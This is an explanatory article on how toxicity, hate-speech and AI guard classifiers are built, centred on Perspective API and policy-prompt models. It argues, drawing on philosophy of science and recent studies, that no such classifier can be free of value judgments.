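# Value judgments in toxicity, hate-speech and AI safety classifiers

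## How a policy classifier is built and used

A policy classifier is a program that scores or labels a text according to whether it breaks a stated rule. The rule may concern toxicity (broadly, rudeness that spoils a discussion), hate speech (attacks on people for their religion, race, sexuality or a similar trait) or, in AI products, unsafe content such as help with building a weapon. A person or other software then acts on the score or label.

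News sites were among the early users. The New York Times ranked readers' comments for its moderators with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that other programs can call over the internet (Jigsaw, 2021). Classifiers now make the first pass on almost all major social platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals or label training data, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of all content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, by June 2026. The company was aiming for more than 90% in some content formats by the end of the year.

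AI developers use classifiers at two further points. Before training a language model, they may score the training text and remove whatever scores too high. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google and DeepMind have both reported doing this. Once a chatbot is running, developers can add guard models, which are language models used as policy classifiers on users' messages and the chatbot's answers. In some of OpenAI's launches, this kind of checking took up to 16% of total computing power, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

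### From a rule to an action

People usually build a policy classifier in seven steps, and they make choices at each one. The harmless sentence "We fought hard for queer rights" illustrates those choices, because "queer" was long a slur and many people now use it for themselves with pride. Most of what follows about Perspective's construction comes from *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), which draws on interviews with people on the project and on the project's public documents.

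Someone first writes a category definition, which states what a label such as "toxic" covers. A sentence that contains a slur but attacks nobody would violate a rule against slurs as words, but not a rule against attacks on people. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* ties toxicity to rude comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion, but doesn't specify whose departure counts.

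The builders next choose texts to label. Perspective's builders drew partly on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. The choice of texts determines the contexts in which the model sees each word. In Perspective's training set, most comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a training page for developers. The model therefore learned to link the names with abuse, even though the labels were right. Similarly, "queer" will appear mainly in insults unless the sample includes enough ordinary sentences about queer rights.

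Annotators, who label these texts, need instructions. For Perspective, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. This choice matters because an annotator who cannot see the thread cannot tell a campaigner's memory from a mocking quotation. Whoever writes the instructions also has to decide whether to mention reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use to express solidarity or pride) or leave each annotator to guess how to rate them.

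Ten people will often disagree, so an aggregation rule turns their answers into a single gold label, which counts as correct in training and testing. Suppose three of the ten mark the sentence toxic because of "queer". A majority vote labels it "not toxic" and does not record the three objections. A rule that keeps proportions gives it a score of 0.3. VentureBeat described this approach for a public Jigsaw dataset, where seven "toxic" ratings out of ten might become a 70% likelihood that a reader finds the comment toxic. A very cautious company could treat two objections as enough, and the sentence would then enter the training data as an example of abuse.

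Training is the most mechanical step. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the gold labels. In the version of Perspective that Rieder and Skop describe, software turned each word into a list of numbers that captures how people typically use it, and a neural network learned which words and combinations go with which label. Even this step involves choices. Jigsaw's engineers had the model score each text alone, without the author's history or the earlier comments, and they offered a faster but less accurate version for sites that needed near-instant answers. The trained model gives the sentence about queer rights a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is 0.62, an invented figure, and that "queer" and perhaps "fought" raised it.

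Whether 0.62 is high depends on the threshold, the score above which the system acts. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation for a commenting tool that news publishers use, gives a default threshold of 0.8 for Perspective's scores. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a tool for cleaning AI training data, by default keeps only texts that score 0.5 or less. A sentence that scores 0.62 would therefore appear under a news article but be removed from a training set. Both defaults are defensible, because a newspaper must answer to the reader whose comment it blocks, while a developer with a vast supply of text may hardly notice one lost line.

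Finally, someone decides what action a score triggers. Under Coral's settings, a comment that scores above the threshold triggers a warning, and the writer can reword it. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a moderator, who accepts or rejects it. A campaigner whose sentence scored 0.85 might find that the easiest way to get it through was to delete "queer". The gaming platform FACEIT instead used Perspective's scores to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator. When a classifier filters training data, the writer gets no warning and cannot appeal. Jigsaw itself advised against fully automated moderation, because machine-learning models will always make some mistakes.

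### Scores, thresholds and errors

A false positive is acceptable content that the system flags, and a false negative is violating content that it misses. The table below applies the two default thresholds to five texts under a rule against insults and threats. The scores are made up for illustration.

| Text | Breaks the rule? | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We fought hard for queer rights" | No | 0.62 | Flagged: false positive | Passed: correct |
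| A crude insult to another commenter | Yes | 0.93 | Flagged: correct | Flagged: correct |
| The same insult, misspelled | Yes | 0.70 | Flagged: correct | Passed: false negative |
| A threat in polite words | Yes | 0.35 | Passed: false negative | Passed: false negative |
| "Thanks, I had missed that article" | No | 0.03 | Passed: correct | Passed: correct |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 stops the classifier from flagging the harmless sentence about queer rights, but also makes it miss the misspelled insult. No threshold can sort all five texts correctly, because the polite threat scores lower than the harmless sentence, and any threshold low enough to catch the threat also flags the sentence. Only a change to the training texts, the labels or the model could put the scores in the right order.

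Rieder and Skop point out that Perspective's scores estimate how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic. The scores don't measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a serious threat.

### Rules supplied as a prompt

A classifier trained on labelled examples "never actually sees the safety policy", in OpenAI's words, and has to infer the policy from those examples. When the policy changes, people must gather or revise labels and train the classifier again.

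Large language models made another design possible. A developer writes the rule out in ordinary language and gives it to the model, together with the content, at the moment of use. This written rule is a policy prompt. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, set out the approach from their work at the streaming company Spotify. The arithmetic is simple. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the input is a task instruction, a policy and a piece of content joined end to end, and the output of interest is

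P(violation | instruction, policy, content),

the probability that the content breaks the policy, given everything in the prompt. That probability is a score, and someone still has to choose a threshold for it. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, takes its score from the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a text violates the policy. The usual cut-off is 0.5, according to Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*.

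ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy forbids racial slurs and content that targets people for protected traits, but permits positive references to a protected group. Under that exception, "We fought hard for queer rights" should be allowed. This depends on someone having written the exception and on the model applying it even though some people still use "queer" as an insult.

The new design removes the need to label a fresh training set each time the policy changes, but it leaves the choice of threshold and action as it was. Hartmann and colleagues observe that whoever writes the prompt now sets the definition. That could be a small gaming forum that wants to catch talk of cheating. Guidance that used to go into annotators' instructions now goes into the prompt's wording and examples. Human labels are still used, but where users are less likely to notice them. OpenAI first developed its approach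 in an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding the model for matching human experts' judgments. Meta's moderation model also learned from human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). Palla and colleagues explain that developers often test whether a prompt conveys what its writer meant by comparing the model's decisions with human ones. Annotators, guidelines and aggregation therefore remain part of the system, even for a forum owner who has only written a paragraph of rules.

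Prompts also bring formatting choices that hardly existed before. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing capitals and spacing, affected a language model's performance. *Case as Judge* (2026) makes the same point about moderation, where slightly rewording the policy can reverse the decision on an unchanged post. A careless phrase in a prompt can affect every decision, so it can do more harm than one careless label among thousands in a dataset. The forum owner's control is also limited because, as Neumann and colleagues point out, a policy prompt normally ranks below the instructions of the company that made the model.

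Trained classifiers are still useful. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, its public model for applying policy prompts, in October 2025, it reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better, and that the new model was slow and costly to run on all content. OpenAI itself uses both designs together. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small trained classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a reasoning model then checks it against the written policy.

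Accounts from Meta show how hard it is to judge the change from outside. Employees told the Guardian that AI moderation had been a "mess" that missed nuance and removed acceptable posts, especially in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 percent more violations. Both accounts may be true, since average accuracy can improve while errors accumulate in particular languages or kinds of speech. Meta's figure for mistakes also depends on gold labels, because nobody can count mistakes without first deciding the right answers.

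### Perspective API

Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, is the best documented policy classifier, and much of the evidence about how these choices work in practice comes from it. The project grew out of research with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The New York Times contributed 16 million moderated comments, which Jigsaw used for a separate set of models. Perspective was free and fast, and needed only a short text as input.

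By February 2021, Jigsaw's Perspective API was handling 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues treat that figure as the peak, but Jigsaw's undated summary, *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, gives a figure of almost two billion uses a day. The larger number is probably the later one, because the summary lists 18 languages and the 2021 announcement listed only six.

Researchers have also used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues searched three academic databases, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline to compare with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion for social science, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. In the 140 papers that used Perspective for evaluation, measurement or filtering, its errors could carry over into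 the results.

Perspective played a larger role in AI development than its makers had planned. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, explained the standard test. Researchers give a language model the beginnings of sentences that are likely to provoke something offensive, then send its completions to Perspective for scoring. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all used the method. A developer could use Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to score the finished model. If Perspective wrongly scored "queer" as abusive, the filter would remove harmless uses of the word, and the model would then get a better test score for avoiding it.

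The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, researchers can still use these scores to study Perspective's past behaviour, but they will not be able to score new text with it.

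Many of Perspective's faults are known largely because Jigsaw was open about the system. The company published training data, papers on the system's design and descriptions of how its models performed. It also tested the models for bias, published a failure of its own, and ran a public competition on the problem. Approved outsiders could test their own sentences on Perspective, up to a quota. Hartmann and colleagues caution that no comparable evidence exists for closed competitors, and that the volume of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse. In one comparison they cite, Perspective performed very poorly on real-world hate speech but still beat the academic models.

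Jigsaw's openness did not extend to the annotation process. It did not document who the annotators were, and it retrained the model without announcing every change. An outsider who found that Perspective scored a harmless sentence as toxic could prove the error, but often could not tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they labelled.

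## What "neutral" could mean, and the arguments that no classifier is free of values

When people call a policy classifier neutral, they may mean any of four things. A classifier is *value-free* if nobody had to make a value judgment to build or run it. (A value judgment is a judgment about what is good, harmful, fair or worth protecting, which facts alone cannot settle.) It is *uniform* if it applies one rule to everyone. It has *parity* if its error rates, or the shares of content it flags, are equal across groups. It is *faithful* if it applies a stated policy as written, whatever the merits of that policy.

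A classifier can meet some of these standards and fail others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases that people have labelled as hateful or not. They focused on 421 templates that repeat the same sentence for each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. For each group, they calculated how much more often a model missed a hateful sentence about that group than the same sentence about the other six.

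One run added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists protected characteristics, including sex and national or ethnic origin, but not immigration status. With the definition in the prompt, one model, Hy4 Preview, missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had caught without it, and its explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list.

| Sense of "neutral" | Met in these 13 cases? | Reason |
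|---|---|---|
| Value-free | No | Someone chose which characteristics to list |
| Uniform | Yes | The test for every group was whether the definition listed it |
| Parity | No | The model missed attacks on immigrants that it caught when they targeted other groups |
| Faithful | Yes, read literally | Immigration status is not on the list |

A less literal reader could treat hostility to immigrants as hostility to people of foreign origin, which the definition covers. HateCheck labels these sentences hateful, which conflicts with a literal reading of its own definition.

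The definition does list sex, but Hy4 still missed attacks on women that it caught when they targeted other groups. Its excess miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points without the definition and 6.7 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. For immigrants, the excess rose from 2.9 points to 6.7 with the definition. Measuring only parity would not distinguish these two 6.7-point gaps, even though the misses about women violated the stated policy and much of the gap for immigrants came from following it.

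Parity results also depend on the test material. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless test cases about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the templates shared by all seven groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points. Anyone who promises parity must also choose how to measure it, since reasonable measures can conflict.

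The rest of this section is mostly about the claim that a classifier can be value-free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, almost everyone accepts that values play a role in choosing what to research and in applying the results. The dispute is about the stage in between, when scientists gather evidence and accept or reject a theory. Similarly, few people would deny that a decision to build a hate-speech classifier reflects a concern about hate speech. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* therefore sets aside the claim that values helped cause an algorithm to exist, which is trivially true. The useful question is whether the algorithm's designers need value judgments as reasons for their choices.

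### Declared and hidden value judgments

A value judgment is declared when the people responsible for it publish it and present it as a choice, so that anyone who disagrees knows what to contest. HateCheck's list of protected characteristics is a declared judgment, because a reader can see that immigration status is missing and object.

Some value judgments are hidden because nobody publishes them. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. The later version may well have been better, but Jigsaw kept no public log of changes, so outsiders could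 not discuss where the line between acceptable and toxic language had moved, or why.

Other value judgments are visible but look like neutral technical choices. Training a classifier to make as few mistakes as possible gives every mistake the same weight, as Karaca (2021) explains in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*. Deleting a harmless joke then counts as much as leaving a death threat online. Few people would defend that weighting if asked directly, but it rarely comes up because it is the default.

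A published rule can also hide a value judgment if it differs from the rule in use. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its annotation scheme let annotators apply the label if *either* condition held. Annotators could therefore label friendly swearing between teammates as toxic because it is rude, even though it drives nobody away. They could also label a polite but graphic account of a massacre as toxic because it might make readers leave. Neither comment meets the published definition. This mismatch is worse than publishing no definition, because people who read the definition will think they know the rule.

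People can declare a value judgment without revealing their motives. Sterkenburg gives the example of a politician who votes to expand health care for elderly people because he owns a nursing home company, but defends the vote by pointing to inequalities in care. The public can assess that defence without knowing about the company. Similarly, a platform might ban profanity to please advertisers but publish a different reason, and critics could still test whether that reason supports the ban.

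### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known version of the argument is older. It comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Applied to a classifier, it runs as follows:

1. To act on a text, a moderation system must treat the claim "this text breaks the rule" as true or as false.
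2. The evidence never makes that claim certain.
3. Someone must therefore decide how much evidence is enough.
4. How much is enough depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgment.

It follows that nobody can set up the system without making a value judgment. Rudner argued that testing a drug for a poisonous ingredient requires much stronger evidence than checking a batch of belt buckles, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. He also noted that the usual cut-offs for statistical significance, such as 5%, had become customary without strict theoretical justification. A classifier's default threshold can become customary in the same way.

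Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her main case began with a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled the labels by majority vote, and an article about the work called four votes out of seven a consensus. Calling every doubtful growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which can lead to weak regulation, while calling every doubtful growth cancerous risks needless costs for industry. Annotators labelling "We fought hard for queer rights" without any context face much the same problem.

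Douglas considered whether blinding would solve the problem. If pathologists did not know which rats had received dioxin, a habit of strictness or leniency might affect all the rats equally and cancel out. But the higher doses left visible liver damage, and most of the doubtful growths were in those rats. Blinding annotators is even harder, because a word like "queer" is part of the text they have to judge. If doubtful cases cluster around such words, a habit of marking doubtful cases toxic will mostly affect the people who use them.

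In Douglas's account, values help determine how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence themselves. Her account therefore does not allow people to label a text hateful because they would like it to be.

#### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave each user to weigh the consequences. Suppose that a batch of polio vaccine is probably, but not certainly, free of live virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet to give the vaccine to a monkey but too low for a physician to give it to a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both.

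He used the example of skating on a frozen lake to show how a user would do this. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that the ice will hold, and that a fall would be exactly as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good. The expected value of skating is (4 × 1) − (1 × 1) = 3, so it is rational to skate. If the odds stay the same but a fall would be five times as bad, the expected value is (4 × 1) − (1 × 5) = −1, and it is rational to stay on the shore.

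Perspective, whose customers chose their own thresholds, seems to fit this division of labour well. But the arrangement works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of texts scored 0.8 really are violations, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's scores were not. Jigsaw adjusted them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike almost any real forum. Suppose that 62% of the comments scored 0.62 in such a dataset are toxic. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, and all else is equal, the odds for a comment with the same score would be

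(0.62 / 0.38) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.086,

which is a probability of about 8%. A moderator who read 0.62 as "probably toxic" would be badly misled. Asking a language model how confident it is does not reliably help either. In Wang and Song's tests, 84% of the mistakes by one model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, came with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

Better engineering can fix much of this, since developers can recalibrate scores for a particular forum. Value judgments that enter during training are harder to remove. Karaca shows that the same data will produce different models depending on how developers weight false positives against false negatives. Suppose a lenient model wrongly flags 10 comments and misses 40 violations, while a strict one wrongly flags 40 and misses 15. If all mistakes count equally, the lenient model is better, with 50 mistakes against 55. If a missed violation counts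 double, the strict model is better, with a weighted total of 70 against 90. A customer who later chooses a threshold applies it to scores that already reflect the developers' weighting. Weighting all mistakes equally is also a judgment about which mistakes matter.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.62 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.62, so the same argument applies to that hypothesis. Jeffrey responded that scientists should not accept that kind of hypothesis either, though he admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Rudner's answer has limited force against a classifier, since a program can output 0.62 without anyone accepting a hypothesis. It applies better to a developer who tells customers that they can treat 0.62 as a probability.

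Later defenders of value-free science dropped the demand for exact probabilities. An expert can instead give a range or a conditional conclusion, and careful enough wording can make the statement practically certain. For example, a developer could report that a comment is probably toxic *if* "toxic" means what most of a particular group of annotators called toxic. *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier 2021) recommends that advisers treat values similarly, by stating social values as separate premises without endorsing them and working out different policy packages for different goals. A classifier's supplier could do this by publishing a strict and a lenient setting and explaining the purpose of each.

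Hedging, however, makes a score less useful. A moderator with thousands of comments to review can do little with a score "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9", so the developer has to balance usefulness against the risk of error. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. Moderation leaves even less room for nuance, because a comment ultimately either appears or does not.

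The person who runs the system may not have made the value judgment themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi replied to Rudner that scientists take on their profession's standards of evidence, which leaves the individual little room for moral choice. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) considers people who follow a convention without thinking or rely on an opaque algorithm, and suggests that the values involved may belong to institutions or to people who acted earlier. For example, a volunteer moderator who leaves a commenting tool at its default threshold of 0.8 may not have weighed the two kinds of error, but the default still favours one over the other.

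Developers can therefore follow Jeffrey and keep judgments about how bad each error would be out of a score, provided that they calibrate it and do not build those judgments into training. They still cannot keep such judgments out of a working moderation system, and Jeffrey did not claim they could. The physician and vet in his example each decide by their own values.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the algorithm itself could be value-free in principle. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that it could not, because data never determine which general pattern to infer, so designers must add assumptions. Sterkenburg thinks parts of this argument are too hasty, since machine-learning theory often provides reasons for a design that concern only predictive accuracy. But he agrees that value judgments become unavoidable when people put the theory into practice. It is easier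 to show that values are involved in policy classifiers than in most algorithms, because the categories they predict are partly moral.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers use the term *thick concept*, which goes back to Bernard Williams, for an idea that describes something and evaluates it at the same time. "Cruel" is a standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hilary Putnam the argument that such concepts prevent science from being value-free, and illustrates it with the phrase "dangerous technology", which describes an uncertain risk and also passes judgment on it. For a classifier, the argument has three premises:

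1. Words such as "hateful" and "disrespectful" describe a text and condemn it at the same time.
2. People cannot reliably tell which texts such a word covers unless they understand what makes those texts objectionable.
3. Annotators apply these words when they label examples, and the classifier learns to reproduce their labels.

If labeling a comment disrespectful depends on a view about how much respect people are owed, the label is not purely factual. Suppose a commenter addresses a judge by her first name. Two annotators may agree about the words, tone and setting, yet disagree about whether the comment is disrespectful because they disagree about how much deference people owe to judges. No further fact about the comment would settle their disagreement.

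The best objection is that a rule-writer can replace the thick word with a descriptive rule, such as "contains a word on this list" or "calls for violence against a group named below". Whether a text fits the rule is then a factual question, and people with opposite moral views can give the same answer. An annotator who thinks the rule is far too strict can still apply it correctly. The objection is strong, and it explains why detailed policies can make labels more consistent.

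John Dupré, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, argued that people can often translate a thick description into neutral language, but that the translation loses something because the original word tracked a human concern. For example, a word list flags a campaigner who writes about "queer rights" but lets through a politely worded threat. Rule-writers add exceptions to fix such errors, and these tend to bring evaluation back. ShieldGemma's exception for positive references to a protected group, for instance, requires someone to decide what counts as positive. Even when a rule is purely descriptive, choosing it over another is a value judgment.

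Wang and Song's results show how hard it can be to separate disagreement about a rule from simple error. Even with the definition in the prompt, one model, DeepSeek Flash, did not classify a threat to murder "that woman" as hate speech, on the ground that it targeted an individual, not a group. It did classify the same threat as hate speech when it was made against a member of any of the other six groups. This is a mistake by HateCheck's labels, but there is a case for the model's answer, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to point someone out, whereas "that trans person" mentions a trait that the speaker had no need to bring up. Without the definition, Hy4 failed to flag "Women are just so sickening", although it flagged the same sentence about every other group. That is an error under any sensible reading of a rule that covers sex, and correcting it does not require settling a moral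 question.

A developer can also try to avoid value judgments by building a classifier that only predicts how people react. The prediction that seven in ten readers would call a comment disrespectful is a factual claim that can be right or wrong, even though each reader makes a value judgment. But the developer has to decide which readers count, and a platform that removes the comment does more than report their opinion.

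### What the score leaves out

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political trust, and Hartmann and colleagues borrow their terms to describe how toxicity is measured. Toxicity begins as a *concept*, a broad idea that people dispute. Someone narrows it to a *construct*, an explicit account of what to measure, and then builds an *instrument* to measure it. Perspective's instrument included the annotators' form and the trained model. Both steps involve choices that reasonable people could make differently, and those choices affect whose speech the instrument flags. Someone who receives only a score of 0.62 cannot see those choices, so the measurement argument concludes that a score can carry value judgments while appearing to be a simple measurement.

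Wang and Song credit Jacobs and Wallach (2021) with tracing much unfairness in algorithms to this kind of gap, in which a system measures a proxy for the construct and the proxy fits some groups worse than others.

Jigsaw's decision to tie toxicity to people leaving a discussion is a good example of a value judgment. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Other research they cite found that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of sharing on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger reply trees. The same comment can drive one reader away and keep another reading. When a crowd mocks one person, most of the crowd may stay while the target leaves. That thread would count as serious under a definition of toxicity based on harm to the target, but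 might not under one based on the average reader.

The obvious objection is that all measurement involves choices, and that choosing a zero point for the Celsius scale didn't make thermometers biased. If developers publish what the classifier is meant to measure, the annotators' instructions and the labels, outsiders can check whether the scores match. Karaca partly supports this objection. He argues that choosing test data may require value judgments, for instance about fairness, but that comparing a model's predictions with fixed labels does not. On this point he sides with Jeffrey against Douglas.

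Hartmann and colleagues report a study that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility. Across all thresholds, the best F1 score was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets caught, and 1 is perfect.) The low score shows that researchers cannot treat toxicity scores as a measure of incivility. It does not prove that Perspective measured toxicity badly, because the two are different constructs.

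But agreement with labels can't show that the construct was a good choice. Hartmann and colleagues point out that most toxicity benchmarks were labeled under the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a high score shows that a classifier reproduces the scheme, as the scheme's critics would expect. Overall accuracy can also hide uneven treatment. All four of Wang and Song's models had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless cases) above 0.95, including the two that missed markedly more attacks on women.

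What counts as an error is not always clear. Wang and Song found 26 test cases that all four models got wrong, compared with about three expected if the models' errors were unrelated. In 24 of these, the models flagged abuse of an individual or of an unprotected target, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels as not hateful because it attacks no protected group. The models applied a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark does. A platform that wants to remove all personal abuse might prefer the models' answers.

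The objection therefore answers half of the measurement argument. Disclosure can end the concealment and let outsiders test the instrument against its stated purpose, but they still have to argue about the purpose itself.

### Which kinds of neutrality are possible

A policy classifier cannot be value-free. People write a content policy to separate speech they will accept from speech they won't, and a system that acts on uncertain evidence has to favour one kind of mistake over another or treat them as equal. This argument does not depend on more ambitious claims about algorithms in general. Some parts of the work can still be free of social values, such as counting how often a model's predictions match a fixed set of labels.

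Developers can make a classifier uniform across groups to a useful degree, and they can test this by swapping one group's name for another's in the same sentence. Uniformity is worth pursuing because unexplained differences between the results are hard to defend under almost any policy. It is not enough, though, because a uniform rule can still leave out people who need its protection, and not every difference is an error, as the threat against "that woman" shows.

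A developer can aim for parity in the rate of one kind of error on one set of texts, but cannot expect parity in everything at once. Anyone who promises parity should therefore state which errors and which groups they mean.

Faithfulness to a published policy is the most practical goal. No classifier will be perfectly faithful, but outsiders can measure how close it comes. This kind of neutrality does not make decisions fair, since a faithful classifier will also apply a bad policy. But people who dislike the policy still have reason to want a faithful classifier, because they can then object to the rule that is actually in force. Rudner took a similar view of science in 1953, proposing that objectivity lies at least partly in being precise about which value judgments people are making.

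## Category definitions: what counts as toxic, hateful or unsafe

The people who write a category's definition settle moral questions before anyone labels an example. These include whether insulting men is as bad as insulting women, and whether an unproven accusation against a politician counts as abuse.

### Toxicity as whatever drives people away

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition grew out of its meeting with women targeted by Gamergate. Rieder and Skop recount that the team concluded that harassment stops people from expressing themselves, and supported this with a Pew Research Center finding that 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. Many news sites had also closed their comment sections because sorting the comments cost too much, although they would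 have preferred to keep them open, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which announced Perspective.

Jigsaw's definition is based on the value of participation. Jigsaw could present moderation as a way to get more people talking, which is an attractive aim, but a site could reasonably choose a different one. The New York Times' moderators had labels for "incoherent" and "unsubstantial" comments as well as for attacks on authors and other commenters. A friendly, rambling comment that adds nothing can therefore meet Jigsaw's standard but not the newspaper's. A site that cares most about equal treatment would worry about other comments, such as a calm post arguing that followers of one religion should lose the vote, even though that post might keep people talking for days.

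The definition also rests on a factual premise, that rude comments make people leave. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran the field experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite against this premise. In July 2022 they recruited desktop users in the United States, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. They randomly assigned 391 people to treatment and 351 to control. The extension only recorded activity for the first two weeks. For the next six, it hid posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from the treatment group whenever a classifier scored the text above 0.3. It did not notify users or leave gaps on the page. For English text the classifier was Detoxify, an open model trained on Jigsaw's public data, which annotators had labeled using nearly the same definition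 of toxicity.

An extension that hid toxic comments reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, the opposite of what we would expect if such comments drove people away. It hid about 7% of the content and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Advertising impressions fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. A combined index of engagement, which included time, posts, reactions and clicks, fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small but measurable drop. People spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. Their own writing also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

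A second experiment, with 4,120 survey participants, suggests a reason. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments underneath, though they did not necessarily enjoy the posts. Participants rated a hateful post as less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read such posts again. But they rated a profane post as more entertaining than its milder version. Jigsaw's definition groups hatred with swearing because both supposedly drive readers away, but these participants reacted to them differently.

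The premise therefore looks wrong about the average reader, but it may still be right about some people. The participants were heavy users who were still active on social media in 2022, so the sample could not include anyone whom harassment had already driven off. Others may stay but keep quiet, as people did in the Pew figure. Jigsaw's instructions to annotators did mention giving up on sharing one's perspective, but its short public definition leaves that out. Readers also differ in what they tolerate. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

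A later trial, partly funded by Jigsaw, raises doubts about the aim as well as the premise. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and hid content that scored above 0.33 on Perspective. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression increased by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group, and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding a similar amount of non-toxic content had no such effect. The researchers think hostile posts often come from people the reader knows and carry news about what those people care about. They do not conclude that moderation is futile, and they cite evidence linking online hate speech to violence against minorities.

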